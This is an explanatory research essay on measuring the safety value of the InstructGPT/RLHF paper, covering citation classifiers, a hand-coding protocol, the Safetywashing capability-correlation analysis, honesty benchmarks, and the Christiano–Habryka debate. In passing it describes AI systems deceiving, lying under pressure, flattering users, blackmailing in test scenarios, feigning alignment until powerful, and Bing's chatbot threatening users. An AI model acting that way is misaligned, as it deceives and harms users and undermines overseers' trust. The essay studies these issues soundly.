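For method citations, the classifier had 89.5% precision and 80.8% recall, so it missed about one in five. Its F1 was 84.9% for method citations and averaged 84.0% over the three categories. It tended to label too many citations as background.

Function alone doesn't tell us whether a citation is a safety citation. Four invented works that cite InstructGPT show why:

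| Citing work | Function | Kind of citation |
|---|---|---|
| A company uses RLHF to make its chatbot write better emails | Method | Capabilities |
| A laboratory uses RLHF to teach a model to refuse to help with weapons | Method | Safety |
| An essay explains why human feedback may fail for very powerful systems | Background | Safety |
| A paper on a faster chatbot mentions InstructGPT in its introduction | Background | Capabilities |

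Counting only method citations would drop the essay's citation but keep the company's. For a paper whose method became standard in products, this could easily raise the share of citations that come from capabilities work. SciCite also classifies citations that motivated the new work as background. If a safety researcher built a whole project on InstructGPT's tendency to follow harmful instructions, the citation would get the same label as a passing mention.

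Semantic Scholar's "highly influential" flag raises the same difficulty. The flag marks citations where the cited work had a significant impact on the citing one, according to the site's *Our Product* page. A machine learning model identifies them from factors such as how often the citing paper mentions the work and in what context. The idea goes back to *Identifying Meaningful Citations* (Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni, 2015), which called a citation important if the new paper used or extended the cited work, and incidental if it only compared results or discussed related work.

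For that study, an expert labelled 465 citations from computational linguistics and judged only 14.6% of them important. A second expert checked some of the citations and agreed with the first on 93.9% of those. The classifier was less reliable, with a precision of about 65% when set to find 90% of the important citations. In a set of this size, it would flag about 94 citations, 61 of them important and 33 incidental.

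The flag did much worse in a later check on medical and social research. In *Evaluating Research Impact Based on Semantic Scholar Highly Influential Citations*, Dardas, Sallam and colleagues (2023) looked at 618 publications about COVID-19 from Jordanian institutions. Semantic Scholar had flagged 413 of the publications' 9,029 citations (4.57%). Dardas and colleagues inspected the 217 flagged citations of ten publications by hand and considered 33 of them (15%) truly influential. For one publication, they found none among 38.

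Semantic Scholar also labels citations by function, but at least 64% of the 9,029 citations had none of its three labels. Unless the index covers machine learning far better, its labels would leave most of InstructGPT's citations unsorted.

### Language models as classifiers

General-purpose language models can now classify citations with little special training. Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues (2025) tested twelve small and medium-sized open models in *Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* The best had 14 billion parameters and reached an F1 of 80.4% on SciCite when given five examples of each category. Fine-tuning raised this to 86.8%, still below 89.5%, the best earlier result the paper lists.

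They also used an older dataset whose six categories separate citations that motivate a paper from those that give background. This would be more helpful for finding safety citations like the one about harmful instructions, but the best model scored only 61.7%, or 68.5% with fine-tuning.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, used a newer commercial model, Gemini 3 Flash, to judge whether a citation supports the cited work, contrasts with it or merely mentions it. In 1,746 papers from leading conferences on language processing, it classified 21% of citations as supporting, 19% as contrasting and 60% as mentioning. Three people also labelled citations so that the team could check the model. Its agreement with the majority of them, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.60. Kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

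κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.60, the model's labels are useful for describing thousands of citations as a group, but individual labels will often be wrong.

Using language models to write citations can also change their apparent purpose. Liu and colleagues removed citation sentences from papers and had six language models write replacements. When the human sentence was contrasting, the replacement was also contrasting in only 35 to 51% of cases, and supporting in 13 to 31%. If researchers let a model draft their related-work sections, a criticism of RLHF could become an endorsement, and even a correct classification of that sentence would misrepresent what the researchers thought.

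The work closest to sorting InstructGPT's citations by purpose is *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), which studies how scientists adopt foundation models, large models that others can adapt to many tasks. To determine whether a paper that cites such a model mentions it as background, uses it or extends it, the researchers tried existing classifiers, which had mixed success, and simple rules, such as treating every citation in an introduction as background. They eventually gave OpenAI's GPT-4 models the full text of each paper.

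Reading the whole citing paper should also help classify citations of safety papers, because authors often explain their purpose several pages away from the citation. But the labels "uses" and "extends" cover both safety work and product work, so the classifier would need a separate question about purpose.

### Patents and code repositories

Patents and shared code can show that people have put research into practice. Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia (2024), in *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development*, traced 1,747 responsible AI papers from 2015 to 2022 into US patents and code repositories on GitHub. Only a small share of the papers reached either, and those papers were highly cited. Papers took about a year to reach repositories and up to eight years to reach patents.

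The team compared 174,705 abstracts with a list of keywords and kept the 1% that matched best, so the resulting 1,747 papers are not an estimate of how much responsible AI research exists. The team chose this strict limit to avoid including general AI papers, even though it meant missing some relevant ones.

For InstructGPT, patents would mainly show commercial interest, since people usually apply for a patent on something they hope to sell. Some patents that cite a 2022 paper wouldn't appear until 2030, because the delay can be as long as eight years. Code repositories appear sooner but are harder to interpret. One might contain code for training a chatbot, and another might contain code for testing whether a chatbot deceives its users, so someone would have to look at what each one does. Repositories would also miss some uses of a paper, since companies keep much of their code private and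 a safety researcher can learn a lot from a paper without writing any code.

### A protocol for InstructGPT

None of these tools sorts citations by aim, but people can do so by reading the citing papers. InstructGPT has far too many for anyone to read them all, so the practical choice is a random sample. It could work like this:

1. Download the list of works that cite InstructGPT from one index on one day, merge duplicates, and draw 400 at random.
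2. Have two people independently read each work's abstract and introduction and every passage that mentions InstructGPT.
3. Have each of them code the work's aim: to make AI safer, to build or measure a more capable or useful system, both, or neither.
4. Have each of them also code the citation's function: background, use of the method, or comparison of results.
5. Measure how often the two coders agree, and let a third person decide the remaining cases.

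The "neither" category is necessary because a historian or a psychologist might cite InstructGPT without trying to improve AI. The coders also need a way to record that a work doesn't mention InstructGPT, since indexes sometimes match references to the wrong paper. At ten minutes a paper, each coder would need about 67 hours.

As an illustration, suppose that 80 of the 400 citations, or 20%, turn out to be safety citations. The 95% interval is then:

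0.20 ± 1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80 / 400) = 0.20 ± 0.039

Safety citations would probably make up about 16% to 24% of all the citing works. Semantic Scholar had recorded 18,387 citations by June 2026, so that range means roughly 3,000 to 4,400 safety citations. Halving the width of the range would require sampling four times as many papers.

No published study appears to have done this for InstructGPT or any other safety-motivated paper. A sample of 400 isn't unusual in citation research, however. *SCIRGC* (2025), which presents a system that recommends references and writes citation sentences, labelled the function of 400 citation sentences by hand to test the system's classifier.

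Disagreement between the coders could easily matter more than the size of the sample. Suppose each coder labels 80 of the 400 papers as safety citations, and they agree on 360 papers, or 90%. Two people who each chose 20% of the papers at random would agree 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8²). Correcting for this chance agreement gives a kappa of (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.69. The coders would agree that 60 papers are safety citations and disagree about 40. The safety share would be 15% if only the 60 count and 25% if every paper that at least one coder chose counts, which is a wider range than the interval from sampling.

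Gehrmann's paper on reward models shows how such disagreements could arise. It cites InstructGPT partly to criticise Ouyang and colleagues for not evaluating their reward model or citing earlier research on reinforcement learning for text generation. It aims to get researchers on reward models and evaluation metrics to work together more closely to improve both, and mentions less reward hacking as one benefit. A coder who thinks of reward hacking as a safety problem might choose "safer" or "both", while another might see a paper about better training signals for commercial models and choose "more capable".

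Clear rules would settle some of these cases. For example, the coders could require a paper to state a safety aim in its abstract or introduction. But this rule would miss papers whose authors have a safety aim and don't state it. The compilers of the TAI database tried not to exclude papers merely for failing to mention transformative AI, because they wanted to find researchers at institutions where mentioning it would seem too weird.

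Repeating the protocol for a safety-motivated paper that companies didn't adopt, such as *Inverse Reward Design*, would make the result easier to interpret. If 20% of the citations to InstructGPT and 70% of those to *Inverse Reward Design* were for safety, the difference would be hard to attribute to the coders, as long as they applied the same rules to both.

### When "alignment" means following instructions

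Searching for words such as "alignment", or asking a language model which papers are about safety, would save those hours of reading but could misclassify many of the papers that cite InstructGPT, because people who train chatbots now use the vocabulary of safety research for ordinary product work. InstructGPT contributed to this by using "alignment" to describe training a model to do what customers ask.

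Gehrmann, for example, writes that reinforcement learning plays a major role in "post-training, aligning, and adapting" language models to many tasks. "Aligning" here means something close to making a model useful. A keyword search would count this use, as well as the paper's recommendation of "closer alignment" between two areas of research, where the word has nothing to do with AI systems.

"Human feedback", one of the phrases that Toner and Acharya searched for, is even less helpful here. It is in the title of the InstructGPT paper, so a full-text search would find the phrase in the reference list of nearly every work that cites the paper.

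Researchers who search by keyword know about this kind of problem and usually remove the worst words. Toner and Acharya left out "distributional shift" because people use it throughout machine learning. Septiandri and colleagues dropped "robustness", "accuracy" and "validation" for similar reasons. Dropping "alignment" would be harder to justify, because it is the main word many safety researchers use for their subject, and the search would lose many of the papers it was supposed to find.

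A language model should do better than a keyword search because it can use context. But if it is given only a title and abstract, it may have little context to use. An abstract containing the phrase "better alignment with human preferences" could describe a method for preventing deception or one for writing friendlier emails. The classification of conference papers has the same weakness.

We can calculate how much such mistakes would matter. If the true share of safety citations is p, the classifier recognises a share s of them, and it wrongly labels a share f of the other citations as safety, the share it reports is:

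reported share = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose again that p is 20%, and that the classifier correctly labels 90% of safety citations. If it also labels 10% of the other citations as safety, it will estimate p at 26%. If it mislabels 30% of them because so many product papers mention alignment, the estimate rises to 42%. Applied to all 18,387 citations, it would then count about 7,700 safety citations when the true number was about 3,700. There would be no sampling error, because every citation had been classified, so the result would look more precise than the hand-coded sample but be much less accurate.

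If we know s and f, we can correct for the mistakes by turning the formula around:

p = (reported share − f) / (s − f)

With the figures above, this gives (0.42 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 20%. But somebody has to estimate the error rates by hand. If 320 of the citations in a hand-coded sample of 400 aren't about safety, an estimate of 30% for f would be accurate only to within about 5 percentage points. If f were really 25%, the corrected share would be 26%, and if f were 35%, it would be 13%. This range is wider than the one from the hand-coded sample alone, so a classifier that makes this many mistakes adds little.

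To test how much a classifier depends on the word "alignment", researchers could replace "alignment" and "aligned" with a neutral phrase such as "preference training" in the abstracts of the citing papers it labelled as safety, then run it again. If a paper about friendlier emails then moved out of the safety group, the word was probably responsible for its label. If many papers with a clear safety aim moved as well, the classifier depended on the word for those too, and would probably miss safety papers that never use it.

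The error rate may also change over time. "Alignment" was a much rarer word in product research in 2019 than it is now, so a classifier that relies on it would make more mistakes on recent papers. The share of InstructGPT's citations that come from safety work could then appear to rise even if the true share was flat. Detecting this would require enough papers from each year in the hand-coded sample to estimate each year's error rate.

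## Testing whether a safety result is more than a gain in capability

Sorting citations requires working out what each citing author wanted, but we can also judge a paper by its results. If a paper claims to make AI systems safer, the test is whether they become safer than greater capability alone would have made them. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes of most kinds, so its scores on many safety tests will rise even if nobody has worked on safety.

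### The balance between safety and capabilities

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, argue that safety researchers should be judged by whether their results are more than gains in capability. (An x-risk, or existential risk, is one that could permanently curtail humanity's potential.) In their view, a more capable system avoids more accidents but can also do more damage if someone misuses it or loses control of it. A researcher who raises a safety score by making the model more capable therefore hasn't clearly reduced the overall risk. They call the extra capability a "capabilities externality" and want safety work to have as little of it as possible.

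One of Hendrycks and Mazeika's main examples is modelling user preferences. Search engines, recommender systems and advertisers already use human feedback to improve their products. Training a language model on people's preferences about summaries, answers and code can make it more generally intelligent, because "users prefer smarter models". Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest modelling more lasting human values instead, such as knowledge and friendship. They make a similar point about truthfulness, which combines accuracy, honesty and calibration (having the right amount of confidence in each answer). Accuracy is an ordinary capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on honesty and calibration.

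Some researchers object that they need more capable systems to study long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that other people will build those systems anyway, and that there are plenty of neglected problems to work on in the meantime. This is a good reply for most topics but weaker for RLHF, because nobody could study how a chatbot trained on human preferences goes wrong until somebody had trained one.

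They advise measuring how much a method improves both a safety score and something that tracks general capability, such as accuracy at recognising images. Their example is anomaly detection, which means noticing inputs unlike those a system was trained on. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at it, so a higher detection score might only reflect a better classifier. But some methods improve detection without making the classifier much more accurate.

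### A questionnaire for authors

Hendrycks and Mazeika also wrote a 15-question form for researchers to fill in about their own papers. Seven questions ask for written answers, and eight are boxes to tick if a possible weakness applies. The first eight questions cover long-term impact, including which dangers the work reduces and whether it lowers performance so much that competition would discourage its use. The next six cover the balance between safety and capabilities, and the last is for anything else.

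The researchers who presented representation engineering in 2023 filled in the form for their own work. Representation engineering is a set of methods for reading and changing a model's internal states, for example to make it more honest. Their main answers were roughly these:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How does the work reduce existential risk? | It gives people ways to read and control what happens inside a model |
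| Which dangers does it reduce directly? | Mainly deceptive alignment, where a model pretends to share our goals until it is powerful enough to pursue its own |
| How does it improve safety more than capabilities? | The underlying model stays fixed, and the method only nudges its behaviour |
| How might it hasten capabilities or existential risks? | People may worry less about deception, and developers or countries may race harder |
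| Does the skill go with general ability in people? | Box left empty |
| Does the work advance safety by advancing capabilities? | Box left empty |

The third answer is plausible, since a method that leaves the model fixed has less room to make it smarter. But it is only an argument, and the form doesn't require a measurement. The form also relies on authors to judge their own work, although the question about hastening risks at least makes them argue against their own work.

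Nobody seems to have filled in the form for InstructGPT, but some of the answers are easy to guess. One box is for work that helps with any of a long list of general goals, including helpfulness and "executing clear instructions". InstructGPT would get a tick there, and another for depending on human reliability. The box for competitive pressure would probably stay empty, because customers preferred the trained model. Commercial appeal therefore counts in a method's favour in one box and against it in another, and the form has no rule for weighing the two.

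### Turning the idea into a number

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, replaced the authors' judgement with a calculation. Hendrycks and Mazeika were both on the team. "Safetywashing" is their word for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety, whether or not anyone means to mislead. To find out which safety tests make this easy, they measured how closely models' scores on each test follow their general capability:

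1. They made a table with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The main analysis used 26 openly available chat models. They rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no benchmark counted for more just because its scores were more spread out.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the columns along which the models differed most. This sum is a model's capability score.
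3. They ran the same models on a safety benchmark, arranged so that a higher score always meant safer, and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. This is the benchmark's capabilities correlation.

If z is a model's rescaled result on a benchmark and w is that benchmark's weight, the score in the second step is:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

The scores ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for the largest Mixtral model. This single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table, so a model that did well on one capability benchmark usually did well on the others.

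The third step uses Spearman's correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then without ties:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / [n(n² − 1)]

Suppose we have five models and two safety tests:

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on test A | d² | Rank on test B | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
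| W | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| X | 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Y | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Sum | | | 2 | | 14 |

The correlation ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9, for test A and 1 − 84/120, or 0.3, for test B. Test A ranks the models in almost the same order as their capability, so a company could climb its ranking just by training a bigger model. Test B measures something other than capability, but we can't tell whether that is safety. Even a test that ranked five models at random would have a correlation of 0.3 or higher about a third of the time.

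To decide what counts as high, Ren and colleagues compared the capability benchmarks with one another and found an average correlation of 0.675. They treated anything below 0.4 as low. That cutoff is reasonable, because if a test had nothing to do with capability, 26 independent models would give a correlation beyond about ±0.39 only 5% of the time. But the models weren't really independent, since eight were different sizes of Qwen 1.5.

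### Results by area

About half of the safety benchmarks turned out to be closely tied to capability. These are the main results for chat models:

| Area | Benchmark | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | MT-Bench (conversations graded by a language model) | 0.79 |
| | Chatbot Arena (votes by users) | 0.62 |
| Ethics | ETHICS (recognising what is moral) | 0.82 |
| | MACHIAVELLI (behaviour in text adventure games) | −0.50 |
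| | Sycophancy (not just repeating the user's opinion) | −0.67 |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.37 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 0.29 |
| | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.81 |
| Scalable oversight | GPQA | 0.78 |
| | QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 0.89 |
| Calibration | Brier score | 0.96 |
| | Root mean squared (RMS) calibration error | 0.20 |
| Adversarial robustness | ANLI (questions chosen to fool older models) | 0.82 |
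| | Jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards), three kinds | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Dangerous knowledge | WMDP (biological, chemical and cyber weapons) | −0.88 to −0.81 |

(For the calibration tests, the correlation is with accuracy on a general knowledge exam, not with the capability score.)

A negative correlation means that more capable models did worse. For example, they were more sycophantic and knew more that would be useful for making weapons. Ren and colleagues therefore reject the idea that progress in capabilities makes AI safer overall, even though it improves many safety scores.

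The results for human preferences are the most relevant to RLHF, because MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure roughly what InstructGPT's win rates measured, which is whether people like a model's answers. Ren and colleagues conclude that these tests are very similar to other capability benchmarks. They cite the InstructGPT paper as an example of research guided by broad arguments about risk, which they consider an unreliable approach. Their citation would count as a safety citation under the protocol for sorting citations, even though they aren't recommending the method.

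The two calibration results show how much can depend on the choice of score. Suppose a model gives some answers with confidence c, and a share p of them are right. Its Brier score, for which lower is better, is the sum of two averages:

Brier score = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

The first part of the Brier score measures miscalibration, and the second shrinks as a model's accuracy rises above 50%. A model that is always 100% confident but right 90% of the time scores 0.01 + 0.09, or 0.10. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0 + 0.24. Lower scores are better, so the overconfident model comes out ahead because it is more accurate. RMS calibration error uses only the first part, which makes it much better for comparing the calibration of different models.

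Hendrycks, a member of the team, had led the work on ETHICS, which had one of the higher correlations. Ren and colleagues suggest that ETHICS measures knowledge of morality, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how models tend to behave. They warn against relying on this distinction without measuring, because many plausible arguments about what a test measures had turned out to be wrong.

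### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Part of the same team then tried to build a benchmark that would separate honesty from knowledge. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes and is meant to make someone else believe it. They find out what the model believes by asking it a neutral question several times, such as what the US poverty rate was in 2020. Then they give it a reason to say something false, for example by asking for a misleading press statement. A model that sincerely gets the poverty rate wrong is inaccurate but not dishonest.

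Across 27 models, the amount of computing used in training had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty under pressure. The most accurate models clearly weren't the most honest, but part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring. A model can be scored as lying only if it has a consistent belief to contradict, and smaller models probably have fewer consistent beliefs.

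Other honesty tests also suggest that greater capability alone doesn't make a model more honest. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) found that larger open models were more accurate but not consistently more honest. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 had nearly the same accuracy (86.5% and 85.4%) but very different honesty scores (69.0% and 93.5%). In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), a Dutch evaluation of models for government use, GPT-5 had the highest score for factuality and the lowest for honesty. Across all the models, though, honesty rose slightly with factuality.

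The largest follow-up partly confirms the original results. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 of these for the main analysis. Scores on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability than with scores on other tests in the same group. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative. The findings held for models released before and after October 2024.

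The result for bias seems to conflict with *Safetywashing*, where the three main bias tests had low correlations, but much of the difference may come from scoring. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, was more closely related to reasoning tests than to other bias tests. In one question, a man and a woman both go to the gym, and the model has to say which is strong. The right answer is that we can't tell, but a model can get this wrong because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. *Safetywashing* also reported a high correlation of 0.77 for the BBQ questions that do have a definite answer. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

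Desai and colleagues also compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, and found that sharing a format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject. Most of the capability benchmarks in *Safetywashing* are multiple choice, as are several of the safety tests that correlate with them, while the jailbreak tests aren't. Format could therefore explain some of the difference in how strongly these safety tests correlate with capabilities. TruthfulQA offers some support for this, since its correlation for chat models fell from 0.81 to 0.33 when the models wrote their own answers and a judge scored only their truthfulness. But format can't explain the whole difference, because MT-Bench uses written conversations and still has a correlation of 0.79.

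*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Half of its capability measure was GPQA, a test written for safety research, and the other half was a general knowledge exam. This measure had a correlation of 0.60 with success at retail tasks, 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks, and −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When the team roughly doubled the number of models, the last two correlations changed to 0.34 and −0.16, but the samples were too small to rule out chance as the reason.

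### Limits of the measure

A correlation between benchmarks can depend on which models are tested. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found an apparent trade-off between two kinds of safety, refusing harmful tasks and recognising harmless behaviour, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from those 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues used more models, but theirs date from 2024 or earlier, and a correlation can change as models improve. On TruthfulQA, for example, larger models once did worse because they had learned more of people's misconceptions, but later, even larger models did better.

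A correlation also doesn't show why capable models score higher. Companies that can afford more computing can probably afford more safety training too, and this alone could make safety scores rise with capability. Safety scores can instead fall as capability rises if weak models look safe because they are incompetent. AgentHarm, one of the tests that Wang and colleagues used, counts a harmful task as safely handled if the agent tries to do it and fails.

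Even if capability causes the improvement, the property may still matter. Suppose models give dangerous medical advice less often as they become more capable, but the best one still does so in 5% of conversations. Patients would still be at risk even if the correlation were perfect. Ren and colleagues' argument is about priorities. If a problem will shrink as models grow, safety researchers can do more good elsewhere. In *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post about the paper, they advise focusing on safety problems that scale doesn't solve. This is sensible if the improvement will come soon enough, but a rank correlation doesn't show when a problem will be small enough to ignore.

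The measure also doesn't cover work that doesn't produce a benchmark score. Ren and colleagues left out transparency, anomaly detection and the search for hidden behaviours planted in models because these areas lacked well-established benchmarks. Neither *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* nor the explanation of induction heads has a capabilities correlation. And a high correlation for a benchmark doesn't show that research using it is only capabilities work, since an oversight experiment can use GPQA while keeping the model fixed.

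### What it would take to test RLHF

RLHF is a way of changing models, so it has no place in a ranking of them. To apply the same idea, researchers would have to compare models with and without it. The abstract of the published version of *Safetywashing* offers the approach as a way to analyse new safety methods as well as benchmarks, and the paper's appendix has some relevant data. It gives separate correlations for base models, which have only learned to predict text, and for chat models, which have had further training:

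| Test | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing plain harmful requests | −0.66 | −0.18 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Following precise instructions (IFEval) | 0.17 | 0.58 |

Among base models, the more capable ones were much more likely to produce harmful answers. This tendency was far weaker among chat models, which is a point in favour of chat training. But the table shows only how safety varied with capability, not how safe either group was. It also can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because developers call models "chat models" even when they were trained in different ways, often including imitation of good answers and specific training to refuse.

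Ren and colleagues suggest judging a safety technique partly by whether it makes safety improve with scale, since later models would then become safer by default. A high correlation between safety and capability can therefore count in favor of a method, even though it can count against a benchmark. For example, if RLHF made larger models reliably more honest, honesty would correlate more strongly with capability, and RLHF would deserve credit for that.

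A proper test would begin with copies of one base model. The researchers would train one copy only to imitate good answers and give another RLHF as well, then repeat this at several sizes. They would measure safety and capability each time and subtract the gain in safety that they would expect from the gain in capability alone:

extra safety = change in safety − b × (change in capability)

Here b is the number of points the safety score usually rises per point of capability, estimated from models without RLHF. Suppose b is 8, and RLHF raises the safety score by 12 points and the capability score by 1. The extra safety is then 12 − 8, or 4 points. If the capability score doesn't change, all 12 points are extra safety.

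The result therefore depends on how researchers define capability. RLHF may add very little to scores on standard exams, or even impose an alignment tax, as it did on InstructGPT. With a capability score like the one in *Safetywashing*, nearly all of InstructGPT's gain in truthfulness might count as extra safety. But if capability includes following instructions, as it usually does in this field, InstructGPT's capability gain was very large, and much less of the improvement in safety would count as extra. Researchers would need to choose the definition before seeing the results, or report the results under both.

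Researchers could also vary what the reward model learns. Training one copy on judgements of helpfulness and another on judgements of harmlessness would show whether a safety gain comes from RLHF in general or from asking people about safety. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) proposes a similar check on safety tests, which is to change a model's personality while holding its capability constant and see whether its safety score changes. If the score doesn't change for any trait that should affect safety, the test may be measuring only capability.

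The safety tests would also have to include users who want the model to behave badly. If InstructGPT's tests for toxic text had included only polite users, the results would have made RLHF look safer than it was.

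## Whether use in commercial models is itself a safety benefit

Even if InstructGPT's citations were sorted perfectly, it would still be unclear how much each kind should count. A capabilities citation may deserve no weight as a sign of safety value, because the citing work had another purpose. It may deserve some weight, because a company that adopts a safety method could end up with a safer product. Or it may deserve negative weight, if the method mainly helps companies build dangerous systems sooner. Most of the debate has been about RLHF, and one of its developers has taken part.

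### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano, the lead author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, left OpenAI at the start of 2021. He published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out.

Christiano thinks the simplest plausible approach to alignment is to have people judge what an AI system does, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to act in ways they rate highly. He expects basic versions of this to run into difficulties and possibly to fail completely. The consequences of an action are hard to judge, and a system could behave well in training and later turn on people too quickly for anyone to stop it. More elaborate methods, such as debate, might deal with these problems. But they also learn from expensive human judgements, so somebody first had to show that learning this way was practical. Before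 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it wasn't.

He gives other reasons for starting with the basic method. It is hard to interest people in a speculative flaw in RLHF if nobody has built RLHF or seen the flaw. Building RLHF also tests the arguments about how it will fail, some of which he considers weak. A lot of earlier alignment research was necessary only if RLHF needed an impractical amount of data, so finding out whether it did would help people choose better problems.

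All these benefits come from research, and none requires chatbots to be safer. On this reasoning, most of the 2017 paper's value comes from the safety work that built on it, and a company's use of RLHF matters mainly if it gives safety researchers something useful to study.

Christiano also answers the objection that RLHF makes AI more profitable and so brings dangerous capabilities closer. He writes that RLHF wasn't very important to companies' profits at the time, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He expected it to become more important, but thought somebody else would almost certainly have developed it by then. He compares avoiding RLHF to slow AI down with opposing improvements to the tax code so that people will hate taxes more.

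Christiano adds that a delay might not last, because if companies didn't use RLHF, people would underestimate language models for longer and then invest more suddenly when they noticed their mistake. People in the field call this stored-up progress an overhang. He would rather have the first AI powerful enough to transform society cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because there would be less room for a sudden jump in spending. He also expects most of the useful safety work to happen when systems are close to being dangerous, so he cares more about having time then than earlier.

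Another objection is that RLHF hides problems by training models to avoid behavior that looks bad, while leaving bad behavior that looks fine. Christiano replies that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or deliberately use weak evaluators and have stronger ones check the results. He also doubts that companies without RLHF would look for deeper solutions, and thinks they would use other superficial fixes.

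He thinks each RLHF project needs an argument that it helps address an important failure, because progress on RLHF is not automatically progress on alignment. His examples include preventing rare but disastrous mistakes, getting correct answers to questions that people can't judge, and dealing with models that have information their answers leave out. By this standard, a paper that cites InstructGPT and shows how to make a chatbot's emails friendlier would not count as safety work, even though it improves RLHF.

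In a footnote added much later, Christiano guesses that his work at OpenAI put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not among the top ten. He thinks it may have brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

### Ten billion dollars

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments. He wrote that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. His best guess was that this was worth about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities, and that RLHF deserved most of the credit. He said he had argued for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models, and that its defenders had told him it wouldn't.

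Habryka also doubted that someone else would soon have done the same. He pointed out that no other capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF training between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded. He put that gap at a year and a half, but it was almost two and a half years, which helps his case.

Christiano answered that the underlying model had also improved a lot since GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to users and made it easy to try, at a time when few people knew how good language models had become. In his view, training it to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Some evidence comes from two OpenAI models from 2022, text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained to imitate good answers, and text-davinci-003, which it trained with RLHF. Christiano thought the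 difference between them was real but modest. Another commenter had found text-davinci-002 unimpressive in conversation and ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may have changed other things.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the $10 billion than about which investment to count. Habryka meant investment across the whole industry, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023. He guessed that this total could vary by about half from year to year, and that half of the variation depended on how well products did. Product performance would then account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and ChatGPT for 8% to 20% of that. Once Christiano understood what Habryka was counting, he said he could probably accept an increase of 2% to 5% in total investment.

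They still disagreed about how much ChatGPT's release had sped up the arrival of very powerful AI. Christiano estimated 1 to 4 weeks, and Habryka estimated 8 to 16. Habryka thought the new investment was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards building very powerful systems. Christiano had guessed that a 2% to 5% increase in investment would save 1 to 2 weeks, and multiplying that by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. Habryka's estimate was higher because he also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse. He also worried that having Microsoft and Google in the race would make AI harder to regulate.

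These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, so his figures imply at least 4 to 8 weeks for RLHF. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have done about as well without RLHF, so his estimate for RLHF must be well under 1 to 4 weeks.

All of these numbers are informed guesses, and people disagree about how much a week matters. Christiano thinks that bringing ChatGPT forward by a week mostly took away a week from the period before the world took notice, when few people were working to reduce the risks. If the main damage is more companies racing, as Habryka fears, the number of weeks could understate the harm.

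### Bing's chatbot

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, internally named Sydney, insulted and threatened some users. Habryka returned to the discussion to argue that Sydney showed what a company got without RLHF. He called the chatbot economically unviable and predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it.

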